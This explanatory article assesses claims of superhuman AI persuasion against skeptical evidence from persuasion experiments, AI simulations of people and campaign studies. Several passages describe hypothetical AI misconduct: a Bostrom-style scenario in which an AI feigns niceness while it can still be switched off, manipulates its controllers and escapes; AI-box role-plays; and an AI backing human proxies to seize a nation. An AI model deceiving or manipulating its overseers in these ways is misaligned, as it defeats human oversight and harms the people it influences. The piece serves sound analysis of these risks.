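# Superhuman Persuasion: Claims and Skeptical Replies

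## What is superhuman persuasion, and how is persuasion measured?

Superhuman persuasion is persuasion clearly better than what the best human persuaders achieve. The term comes from the debate about advanced artificial intelligence, in which some researchers and executives expect AI systems to reach that level and skeptics doubt that people are so easy to persuade. In a much-quoted post on 25 October 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, pairs Altman's post with one from October 2026 in which Elon Musk predicted that super-persuasive AI would "one-shot" many people (gaming slang for beating someone with a single blow), perhaps including Musk himself.

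Altman predicted both a level of ability and an order of events. The level has to be defined before later evidence can show whether the order came true. Neither Altman nor Musk specified whom the AI would persuade, of what, or by what means, and much of the disagreement between believers and skeptics comes from their different assumptions about these points.

### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and trade

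Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, without force or payment. The target is the person a persuader tries to influence. Some definitions are narrower. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended the change. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not intend it to convince him.

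*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) classifies persuasion as a kind of influence, alongside coercion and exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances). It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which appeals to evidence and argument, and manipulation, which deceives people or exploits weaknesses in their judgment instead of giving them reasons they could inspect. Deception is the kind of manipulation that creates a false belief.

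For example, a buyer may want a reluctant owner to sell a house. Showing the owner an accurate survey of the failing roof would be rational persuasion. Playing on the owner's fear of growing old alone in a large house would be manipulation, even if every word were true. Forging the survey would be deception, threatening to reveal the owner's affair would be coercion, and offering a higher price would be trade.

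El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence and shame the client's body in the same session. Philosophers also disagree about how to define manipulation. One influential account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), defines it as hidden influence. That definition fits misdirection well but fits nagging and guilt trips poorly, because the target will almost certainly notice them.

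Whether a proposal is coercion or trade depends on the baseline used to judge it. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that someone making a threat proposes to leave people worse off if they refuse, while someone making an offer proposes to leave them better off if they agree. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating in return for some act. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Blackmail is hard to classify for a different reason, because the threatened act, such as reporting a crime to the police, may be legitimate by itself.

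In the dispute about AI, many believers count bribery and blackmail as part of superhuman persuasion, while many skeptics have only talk in mind. The essay *my brush with superhuman persuasion* describes a case where these definitions conflict. Its author writes a newsletter for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, and opened a market on whether the site's users could persuade the author to settle that market as "yes". The author promised to try hard to settle it as "no", estimated about a 20% chance of giving in, and allowed any method except violence or other crimes.

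Threats of bad ratings failed, and so did bribes in the site's own currency, which the author had plenty of. One user sent daily appeals that alternated between aggression and conciliation, then met the author in person. He was pleasant company, and he had a side bet against his son. On the last day, several users pledged a total of about $4,000 to charity, and the author settled the market as "yes".

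Two readers of the essay agreed about what had happened but drew opposite lessons from it. One concluded that bribery and blackmail are the most effective forms of persuasion, so an AI able to discover everyone's secrets and desires would trivially become superhuman at it. The other replied that only the $4,000 had mattered and that the episode had nothing to do with superhuman persuasion. The author asked whether, if an AI were given $10,000 for bribes, the AI or the cash would be doing the persuading. The author suggested using cost as a test, since an AI that got the same result with about $30 of computing would be some evidence of superhuman ability.

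If persuasion excludes payment, the donations were a trade, and the family story and the author's growing guilt were persuasion. Leaving bribery and blackmail out of the definition separates the question of how powerful talk is from questions about money and secrets. Both can still do harm, since an AI that pays or threatens people may achieve its goals.

### Levels of persuasive power

Even with talk alone, "superhuman" can mean several things. A ladder from an online forum sorts the possibilities into six levels.

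| Level | What an AI at this level could do |
|---|---|
| Below human | Win people over on some matters, such as a well-supported idea it is explaining, but less well than a decent salesperson |
| Ordinary human | Persuade about as well as a friend who badly wants something |
| Charismatic leader | Give people goals they would never have chosen, as a few founders and demagogues have done |
| Tailored leader | Do the same to a great many people at once, fitting the appeal to each of them |
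| Hypnotic | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
| Arbitrary control | Produce any action of which the target's body is capable |

The tailored leader has greater reach than the charismatic one. An AI could therefore have superhuman influence over a population even if it were no more persuasive than a gifted human in any single conversation. The claim of arbitrary control is different because it concerns whether words or sounds can steer a brain at all, and the arguments over it draw on neuroscience and computer security.

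The claim that an AI can persuade anyone of anything, which belongs at the top of the ladder, is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that an AI beats the best human persuaders on average. The weaker claim could be true even if the AI's targets mostly keep their opinions. A skeptic who points out that no ten words would make a healthy person commit suicide has answered only the stronger claim. A believer who shows that an AI wins a persuasion contest has not shown that anyone is unable to resist it.

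*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched AI systems against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations with British adults about public policy. The AI systems moved opinion further than the debaters did, but more than half of the people who began opposed to the AI's position did not end up supporting it. The result is evidence of superhuman persuasion at one task, text chats about policy, and with one kind of target, online survey participants.

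It also matters which humans the AI has to beat. *my brush with superhuman persuasion* objected to early announcements of superhuman AI persuasion because beating bored students in a chat window proves little, just as beating randomly chosen people at chess would not make a program superhuman at chess.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Hackenburg and colleagues used a design common in the field. Each participant first rated their agreement with a policy stance on a scale from 0 to 100. The participant then talked with a randomly assigned partner, either an AI or a human who argued for the stance, or an AI that chatted about a neutral subject. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. Afterwards, the participant rated the same stance again.

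Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the conversations. If people could choose their conversation partner, the curious and open-minded might choose the AI more often, and it would look more persuasive than it was.

The people who chatted about a neutral subject are the control group, comparable people who got no persuasive message. Researchers need them because ratings change even without persuasion, as people reconsider, see the news, or answer a little differently the second time.

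Suppose 200 people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should build a tram line" at 40 out of 100 on average. Half are randomly assigned to talk with an AI that argues for the tram, and the other half, the control group, talk with an AI about gardening. Afterwards the first group averages 52 and the control group 42, so the AI's effect is 52 − 42 = 10 percentage points. Reporting the first group's full rise of 12 would overstate the effect, because the control group rose by two points without anyone trying to persuade them.

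Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the elite debaters moved people by 8.3 points on this measure, and that the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's lead runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points. Because the whole interval is above zero, chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead.

An average can hide very different events. Take the tram example again, and suppose for simplicity that everyone started at exactly 40. Setting aside the drift of two points, any of these patterns gives an effect of 10:

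| What happened to the 100 people | Average change | People above 50 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 rise from 40 to 50 | +10 | 0 |
| 20 rise from 40 to 90, and 80 stay at 40 | +10 | 20 |
| 60 rise from 40 to 65, 25 fall from 40 to 20, and 15 stay at 40 | +10 | 60 |

In the top row, everyone is less opposed to the tram, but nobody has come to support it. In the middle row, the AI has made 20 people enthusiastic and left the other 80 unchanged, which would suit a persuader who needs a few devoted helpers. In the bottom row, the tram would have enough support to win a referendum, but the AI has made a quarter of the audience more opposed to it.

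No experiment can directly show which pattern occurred, because no participant can both have the conversation and go without it. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of initial opponents who talked with an AI ended up supporting the stance, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with the various groups of human persuaders. This suggests more than a small, uniform shift, although some of these people may have started close to the midpoint.

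People's initial views also limit how much persuasion a study can measure. Someone who already rates a stance at 85 out of 100 can rise by 15 points at most. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this limit may explain part of the difference.

Different experiments do not always measure persuasion against the same baseline. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Their comparison group read information cards that favoured one side, rather than chatting about a neutral subject. That design measures what a conversation with an AI adds to reading a one-sided case, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of the whole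 conversation. A ten-point effect would therefore mean different things in the two designs.

### Attitudes, actions and time

Burtell and Woodside recall a distinction that the psychologist Carl Hovland and his co-workers drew in 1953 between an opinion, which is a person's usual answer to a particular question, and an attitude, which is an inclination to approach or avoid something. Modern experimenters usually call their 0–100 ratings attitudes, but many of these ratings are closer to what Hovland called opinions. People can change a rating without giving anything up, and effects on ratings do not reliably predict effects on behaviour.

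For that reason some experimenters measure actions separately. After collecting ratings, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to commit themselves in principle in one task and to give money in another. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. People who had talked with an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. These donations are real behaviour, but with so little money at stake they are little evidence of whether an AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

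The timing of the measurement makes a larger difference than any of these choices. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. Among those who answered about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead. In the charity experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on what they gave. These experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effects.

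## Why would a superintelligence be able to manipulate almost anyone?

Some people predict that a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost every mental task, could manipulate almost anyone. That would take far more persuasive power than any experiment has measured. Proponents argue from history, the variety of human persuaders, the search methods that let computers win at Go, and the power that intelligence has given humans over other animals.

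### The best manipulator so far

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist once doubted that anyone, human or machine, could be better at creating cults than the best cult leaders in history. An AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but nostalgebraist did not expect a "super-Hubbard" who could win over people who normally avoid cults. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disagreed, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reprinted the exchange in *AI 92 behind the curve* (2024).

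Alexander began by placing the burden of proof on anyone who claims that manipulation stops at the current record. He argued that a record is only the most extreme case seen so far and that nobody has evidence that it marks the limit, so better manipulators are probably possible. In his analogy, Socrates might have supposed that nothing could get colder than about 40 °F (4 °C), because Athens probably never did. Socrates would have been wrong by nearly 280 degrees Celsius, and physicists established the real limit, absolute zero, only with careful experiments and a theory to explain them.

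That conclusion is modest and has gained some support. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI systems more persuasive than elite debaters in text chats about policy, so the best humans are not at the limit for that task. But the argument doesn't show how far above the best human performance the limit lies. Sprinters keep breaking records by hundredths of a second, and nobody expects a person to run 100 metres in five seconds. A believer can answer that a fast motorcycle covers the distance in that time because it does not depend on human legs. Similarly, a machine could far exceed human persuasion if the limit comes from the speaker, who tires, forgets and misreads people, but it would gain little if the limit comes from the listener.

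Alexander also thought Hubbard was a poor choice of record holder, because people stop using the words "cult leader" for founders who do much better. He ranked Adolf Hitler above Hubbard. Hitler joined a party of 55 members and became dictator of Germany in about ten years by Alexander's count, though it took closer to fourteen. Alexander ranked Mohammed above Hitler, and called him a genius at creating movements, not a manipulator. Mohammed was a merchant who began by converting his own family, and he ruled Arabia when he died at 62. Alexander wrote that "the level above Mohammed is the one we should be worried about."

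Success on that scale depended on more than skill at persuading. Hitler's party won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37.3% in July 1932. He was already a practised speaker in 1928, and between the two elections the Depression put millions of Germans out of work. He then became chancellor by appointment, having never won a majority in a free election. The 90% approval that Alexander cites dates from the war, when the regime controlled the press and radio and imprisoned its critics.

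Studying only the winners also introduces survivorship bias. If a million equally gifted preachers start with one follower each, and every year each preacher's following either doubles or vanishes with equal probability, then after 20 years about one preacher will be left, with more than a million followers. Biographers would try to explain that preacher's success by charisma, although the other preachers had just as much.

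Alexander's reply about circumstances was that racism and discontent have existed nearly everywhere, yet there has been only one Hitler. This shows that circumstances were not enough, but not that persuasive skill made the difference, since the luckiest of many agitators would also be unique. Alexander's better evidence is testimony about individuals, such as opponents who went to a speech or two out of curiosity and came away devoted to the Nazi cause. The economy can hardly explain a conversion in one evening, though people who listened and left unmoved had less reason to talk about it afterwards.

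An AI might even turn luck to its advantage. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI seeking power could back a portfolio of human proxies and help them take over a nation, like an investor with a stake in a million preachers who needs only one of them to succeed. The essay responds to a friend of the author who believes in a mostly efficient market for power, in which people notice anything that works unusually well and push back, as software does not when someone breaks into it. In reply, the essay points to historical figures who overcame such resistance. Those figures, however, usually had the help of armies, money or a collapsing state as well as words.

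### Borrowing from every persuader

Even the most successful leaders left many people cold. Some believers see this as a reason to expect more from an AI, which would not have to stick to one personality. Their argument goes like this:

1. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders can win people over just by talking.
2. No single one of them succeeds with most people, but most people are open to at least one of them.
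3. An AI could imitate all of them.
4. Therefore an AI could win over most people just by talking.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the groups of people open to each style of persuasion overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 styles and that each works on 10% of people. If being open to one style is unrelated to being open to another, the share of people open to at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the same 10% of people are open to all 20 styles, the share is still 10%, and a persuader who can imitate every style reaches no more people than one who can imitate only one.

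The AI must also know which style fits which person. In the favourable case, an AI that picks one style at random for each person convinces only 10% of them. If it tries the styles one after another, and half of those still unconvinced stop listening after each attempt, it convinces about 18%. Only an AI that picks correctly every time convinces the full 88%.

Language models have so far been better at predicting what works on average than what works on particular people. *The AI interviewer* reports that when researchers used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments, it recovered 76% of the main effects (whether a treatment works overall) but only 47% of the interactions (whether its effect depends on something else, such as who receives it). *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) likewise reports low correlations between GPT-4's predictions and real differences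 in how groups, such as men and women, respond. In experiments, the gains from tailoring messages to personal details have mostly been small.

Believers can reply that an AI need not guess in advance what will persuade someone. Like a good salesperson, it could start with small talk, notice which remarks the person responds well to, and adjust. Language models can already infer personality traits from ordinary chats. An AI could also talk to each voter in private and dwell on whatever that voter already believes, whereas human politicians must give much the same speech to everyone.

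There is a larger gap between the premises and any prediction that an AI could talk people into whatever it wants. Most people may be open to persuasion by someone about something, but a man who buys a car he cannot afford or follows a preacher into a new church has not shown that a stranger could talk him into handing over his employer's passwords. The dealer and the preacher succeed partly because they offer things that their targets already half want. An AI with a goal of its own would need styles of persuasion that work for that goal, and the success of human persuaders is little evidence of how many such styles exist.

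### Searching for the right words

Mowshowitz made his case after a conference in November 2024, where he had met people who took advanced AI seriously but thought humans were already close to the limit of persuasion. He found this view absurd. He argued that an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then add the ability to read every signal a person gives, unlimited time to think and a vast store of knowledge. It would never make a stupid or emotional decision, and it could search through possible conversations with simulated humans. He concluded that such a system would be "a persuasion monster". He left open how early in the development of AI this would happen, and he admitted that his attempts to argue the point had been highly unpersuasive.

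An AI lacks some human weaknesses. It does not lose its temper, and it can do the equivalent of hours of thinking between two sentences. How much that helps depends on how much it can learn about the person. Typed replies reveal only part of what someone feels. A camera or microphone would reveal more, but the AI still could not work out what the person never shows, however long it thought.

A superintelligence could search through possible conversations in a way that no single human can. Mowshowitz names Monte Carlo tree search, a method that helped computers beat the best human players at Go. The program plays out many possible continuations from the current position, tracks which first moves tend to lead to wins, and spends more of its effort on the promising ones. In a conversation, each move would be something the AI might say. A simulated listener would supply the replies, and the program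 would score each imagined conversation by whether the listener was persuaded.

In Go, the rules determine the exact board position after each move and who has won at the end. A simulation of a listener gives only estimates of how the person will reply and whether they have been persuaded, and these estimates get worse with each turn. If the simulator has an 80% chance of getting each reply roughly right, its chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The AI can reduce this error by searching again after every real reply, as Go programs do after every real move, but it would still be choosing each sentence using a partly wrong model of the listener.

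### What a search can gain

A simpler kind of search makes it possible to put numbers on this. An AI writes *n* messages, tries each of them on simulated listeners, and sends the one that scores best. Three quantities determine how much better this message is than an average one:

- *s*, the standard deviation of the messages' real effects, which measures how much they typically differ from the average.
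- *r*, the correlation between the simulator's predictions and the real effects, which is 0 if the predictions are worthless and 1 if they rank and space the messages perfectly.
- *E(n)*, the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve beats the average. It is about 2.5 for 100 draws, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million.

The expected gain is then roughly *r* × *s* × *E(n)*. The winning message's predicted effect is *E(n)* standard deviations above the average prediction, but part of that lead comes from prediction errors that happened to favour it. On average, only the fraction *r* of the lead, measured in standard deviations, carries over to the real effects.

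Suppose that the messages' real effects differ with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. This number is an illustration, not a measurement. The search would then add the following to the effect of an average message:

| Messages tried | Poor simulator (*r* = 0.2) | Middling simulator (*r* = 0.5) | Good simulator (*r* = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 points | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
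| 10,000 | 1.6 points | 3.9 points | 6.6 points |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 points | 4.9 points | 8.3 points |

Trying 10,000 messages instead of 100 takes a hundred times as much work and raises the gain by a little over half. To double the gain from 100 messages, the AI would have to try about two million. Doubling *r* or *s* would also double the gain. An AI with the poor simulator gains less from a million messages than one with the middling simulator gains from a hundred, so more computing power is a weak substitute for an accurate model of people.

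The size of *s* depends on what the AI is asking for. Messages advertising a $50 gadget may differ a good deal in how well they sell it. But if the AI asks a devoted parent to abandon a child, nearly every message may have no effect, in which case *s* is close to zero and searching for a better message won't help.

Believers can argue for larger gains in two ways. First, an AI can search again at every turn of a conversation, and the gains might add up, at least until the listener has little further to move or grows suspicious. Second, real effects may not follow a bell curve. If a few rare messages work far better than anything people have tried, the gain grows much faster with *n* than it does in the table. However, the simulator would have to recognise such a message even though no one in the records it learned from had ever been sent one.

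### How well can AI simulate people?

The best-known estimate of *r* is high and comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play the participants in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The simulated effects correlated 0.85 with the 476 real ones, and GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters. The later version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Memorisation does not seem to explain GPT-4's accuracy, because the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data.

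A persuader choosing among 10,000 versions of the same appeal would need to put a correlation lower than 0.85 into the formula. The 70 experiments tested very different things, and it is easier to tell a strong treatment from a useless one than to rank similar messages. If the simulator's errors stay the same size but the messages differ only a third as much as the treatments in the archive did, the correlation falls from 0.85 to about 0.47. Because *s* is also a third as large, the search gains less than a fifth as much.

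Results outside surveys are mixed. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* notes that GPT-4's predictions correlated poorly with the results of field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. *The AI interviewer* cites another team that predicted the results of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy.

Simulated people can also give realistic answers without responding realistically to persuasion. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models simulate 59,508 real participants in a 62-country experiment that tested 11 interventions to change people's views and behaviour on climate change. The models predicted individual answers about as well as simple regressions did, but their estimates of how much the interventions changed people were off by about 9 points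 on average, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

The errors were largest for actions. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action (0.11). Among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini the correlation was 0.39, and one way of prompting the model raised it to 0.75, so the simulated people acted on their beliefs more consistently than real people did. Li and Ji also rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite. The simulated attitudes generally shifted to match, but the simulated actions followed no consistent pattern. An AI that relied on such a simulator to find words that make people act would often pick the wrong ones.

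All three of those models were small and cheap, and far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Training can also help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments. In studies that their best model had never seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better. Li and Ji found, however, that a better match to people's answers does not guarantee a better estimate of what changes those answers. They also found a prompting method that cut the error from about 9 points to between 5 and 6, but they could tell it was better only by comparing its estimates with the real results.

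Simulations of particular individuals face the same difficulty. The computer scientist Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built a simulation of each person. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. A persuader could learn a great deal from such a simulation about what someone thinks now, but a survey does not test how accurately it predicts what would change that person's mind.

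To improve *r* for persuasion, an AI needs records of real attempts and their outcomes. Skeptics point out that current models learn about people mostly by reading and get almost no practice at influencing them, and that hiring enough humans to practise on would be extremely expensive. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay based largely on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, argues instead that persuasion is a natural and profitable use of AI and is easy to train for. AI companies have enormous numbers of conversations with users, some of which end with the user announcing a change of mind. However, a user who says "you convinced me" may only want to end the discussion. Sales and donations would be clearer signals, but few chats end in a sale.

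### Social manipulation as a superpower

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. The AI would use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted.

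Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. By this definition, an AI would have to be better at influencing people than all the world's advertisers, political parties, churches and governments put together, not just able to beat every human debater.

His argument starts from the premise that having slightly better mental abilities than other animals was enough to make humans dominant. A superintelligence would have a much larger advantage over humans. It would not need to start with social skills, because an AI good enough at AI research could build whatever abilities it lacked. It could therefore come to surpass humanity at manipulation and everything else that matters for power.

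The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the first step. He argued that brains grew far more in the long period before humans appeared than afterwards, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to humans with a human's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since elephants have vastly larger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

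Members of the reading group raised a related doubt. They argued that humans 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but only a tiny fraction of the power, and that most of the difference comes from knowledge accumulated over generations. Another member replied that even Stone Age humans had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did, so intelligence must have given humans some advantage before there were cities or writing. In persuasion, accumulated knowledge may favour the AI, because a language model starts out with much of what people have written about rhetoric, selling and advertising. But humans already have that knowledge, and meeting Bostrom's bar would require much more.

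In Bostrom's scenario, the AI most needs to manipulate people early on, while they can still switch it off. During this stage it pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes. It would have to win over the few people who control it, and if they resisted, it couldn't look for more gullible ones instead. In "AI-box" role-plays, one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. Players have reported both wins and losses but withheld the transcripts, so we can infer little from the role-plays.

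Persuading these people might not take unusual skill. At the 2024 conference, Mowshowitz played the head of OpenAI in a tabletop game about the arrival of superintelligence. He came away thinking that leaders would hand over decisions to AIs that merely appeared helpful and trustworthy, because each would fear losing to rivals who did so first.

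## Why do skeptics think people are hard to manipulate?

Skeptics believe persuasion is limited mostly by the listener. If they are right, an AI could speak far better than any human and still change few minds. They cite a theory about how people decide whom to believe, and field experiments in which professional persuaders had almost no effect.

### Vigilant listeners

The skeptics' theory comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. They compare a message with what they already know, and they consider whether the speaker is competent and whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. When in doubt, they keep their old opinion. Mercier calls these habits "open vigilance".

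In an interview with the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Mercier gave an evolutionary reason, which he credited to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit from it on average. If listening usually harmed listeners, they would evolve to ignore the signals, much as animals that live in dark caves lose their sight.

Mercier's example of a signal that persists between enemies is a gazelle jumping on the spot when wild dogs approach. A sick or old gazelle cannot do this, so the dogs can trust the display. A foetus, by contrast, has no reliable way to show its mother how much food it needs. It produces large amounts of hormones to get more, her body produces large amounts to counteract them, and the foetus ends up with about as much food as if neither had done so.

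Mercier argues that people came to accept far more information from each other because they got better at telling good information from bad. He rejects the idea that humans started out gullible and slowly learned to doubt. Chimpanzees usually ignore a person who tries to help them by pointing at something, and he suspects that the ancestors humans share with them were similarly distrustful. If Mercier is right, people who could no longer tell good information from bad would tend to stop listening, so a deceptive AI would have fewer and fewer listeners.

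However, an argument about averages leaves room for exploitation in particular cases. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks that grow much bigger than them, because a warbler that ignored begging chicks would lose its own young. The stalemate between mother and foetus also depends on both sides having had equally long to escalate, and evolution has had no time to prepare people for language models.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a similar objection, citing junk food, which food scientists design to defeat instincts that once kept people healthy. Mercier replied that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%. He thinks people handle information about as well, and that their main mistake is rejecting what is true. People who refuse vaccines, for example, have usually heard the correct account. But the comparison with food also supports the case for superhuman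 persuasion, since a 10% surplus over years can make a person obese, and an AI that someone consults every day could also persuade them gradually.

Mercier argues that many supposed examples of gullibility involve beliefs that hardly affect what people do. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents has real evidence of a plot and will probably keep quiet out of fear. People who publicly claim that the CIA carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 show no such fear. Talking someone into such a belief is much easier than getting them to act on it.

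Mercier's account is less reassuring about manipulation in conversation than in advertising. He says people readily change their minds when they hear a good argument, and cites experiments in which participants gave up confident but wrong answers to logic puzzles once someone explained the right one. He thinks stubbornness makes most sense when people cannot tell where a claim comes from and cannot argue with whoever makes it. He considers people mostly rational when they talk with friends and colleagues. A chatbot can answer objections as a colleague can, so people may be similarly open to its arguments. They would then be safe only if they noticed bad arguments and false claims, and in experiments with AI they often don't.

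### Ten words

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way."

He argues that a sentence can influence listeners only through what they already believe and want, and that a more intelligent speaker still has only those ten words to work with. Even the best chess program would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. But it is hard to guess how large a handicap skill can overcome. Chess programs trained to play without their queen now beat most people in fast games.

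Caplan also chose an example that favours his argument, because he has every reason to refuse. But the ten words "Your house is on fire and your daughter is inside" would make many parents risk their lives. They would do it because they love their daughter and believe the speaker, whether or not the sentence is true. Caplan's argument is therefore strong against the claim that words could replace what people care about, but much weaker against the claim that deception could exploit it.

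### What professional persuaders achieve

Election campaigns offer a large record of serious attempts to change minds. American campaigns spend heavily on persuasion, hire specialists and have a strong reason to use whatever works. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier experiments on letters, phone calls, home visits and advertising with nine of their own.

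The researchers ran the new studies with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. In the seven studies that used random assignment, voters first took an online survey covering dozens of subjects, so that they would not connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then visited them and delivered either a campaign message or a placebo message, chosen at random. In later surveys, both groups said how they would vote.

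Campaign contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the earlier experiments is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate they consider defensible is one in 175. At one in 800, a campaign would have to contact eight million people to win over 10,000. Replies from rival campaigns do not explain the lack of an average effect, because an opponent could not aim them at only the voters who had received the original message.

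Contacting voters many months before an election appeared to work when researchers measured the effect immediately. The effect was about three percentage points, excluding one unusual study, but it faded before election day. Contact had clear effects even close to the vote in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow a party label.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 professional advertisements on 34,000 Americans over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched one or two political advertisements, or one for car insurance, and then answered a short survey. On average, a political advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was statistically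 indistinguishable from zero.

Coppock and colleagues checked whether these averages hid large effects on particular groups and found little sign that they did. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree. They estimated that the standard deviation of the ads' true effects on voting intentions was about two percentage points.

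That spread is *s* in the earlier formula for an AI's gain from searching for a better message, and it happens to match the value assumed there. An AI that tried 10,000 advertisements of this kind on a middling simulator could expect a gain of about four points over an average advertisement. That would decide many elections, but it is very far from control over individual voters. But the estimate of *s* is uncertain, and an AI might write messages that differ much more than advertisements that one profession made for one electoral race.

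### How much do the small averages prove?

Both sets of experiments measured human persuaders using familiar methods. A trial of every tuberculosis drug available in 1900 would have found average effects near zero, but it would not have shown that no drug could ever work. Skeptics can answer that people have worked on persuasion for thousands of years, with far more money and effort than had gone into tuberculosis drugs by 1900. That makes an easy, undiscovered method less likely, but it does not rule out methods that humans cannot carry out.

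Believers also object that campaign contact is brief and rarely tailored to the individual. This is only partly true of Kalla and Broockman's studies, in which canvassers spoke to voters face to face, asked which issue mattered most to them, and then made their case on that issue. The objection applies better to the advertising experiments. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one more advertisement during a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands, and point out that small effects could add up if people see many ads.

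How hard people are to persuade depends more on the kind of decision than on the length of the contact. Kalla and Broockman suggest that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have heard all the arguments they care to remember and otherwise decide by party loyalty. An AI asking an engineer to skip a safety check would not have to overcome party loyalty or months of opposing advertising. The engineer might resist for other reasons, such as training or fear of being fired, but experiments on voters provide little evidence of how strong those reasons are.

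Kalla and Broockman also found that campaigns could sometimes do much better by identifying persuadable voters. Early in the 2016 race, Working America ran experiments to learn which groups of voters its canvassers could persuade. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state, targeting those groups gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. That is about 45 times the best guess of one in 800. The method worked only in some elections and was very expensive, but an AI that held millions of conversations would collect the necessary data from them.

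Kalla has since helped test language models directly. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. Campaign advertising is therefore not the upper limit of persuasion, even in politics. But survey participants are not in the same position as voters just before an election, when Kalla and Broockman found that effects disappear.

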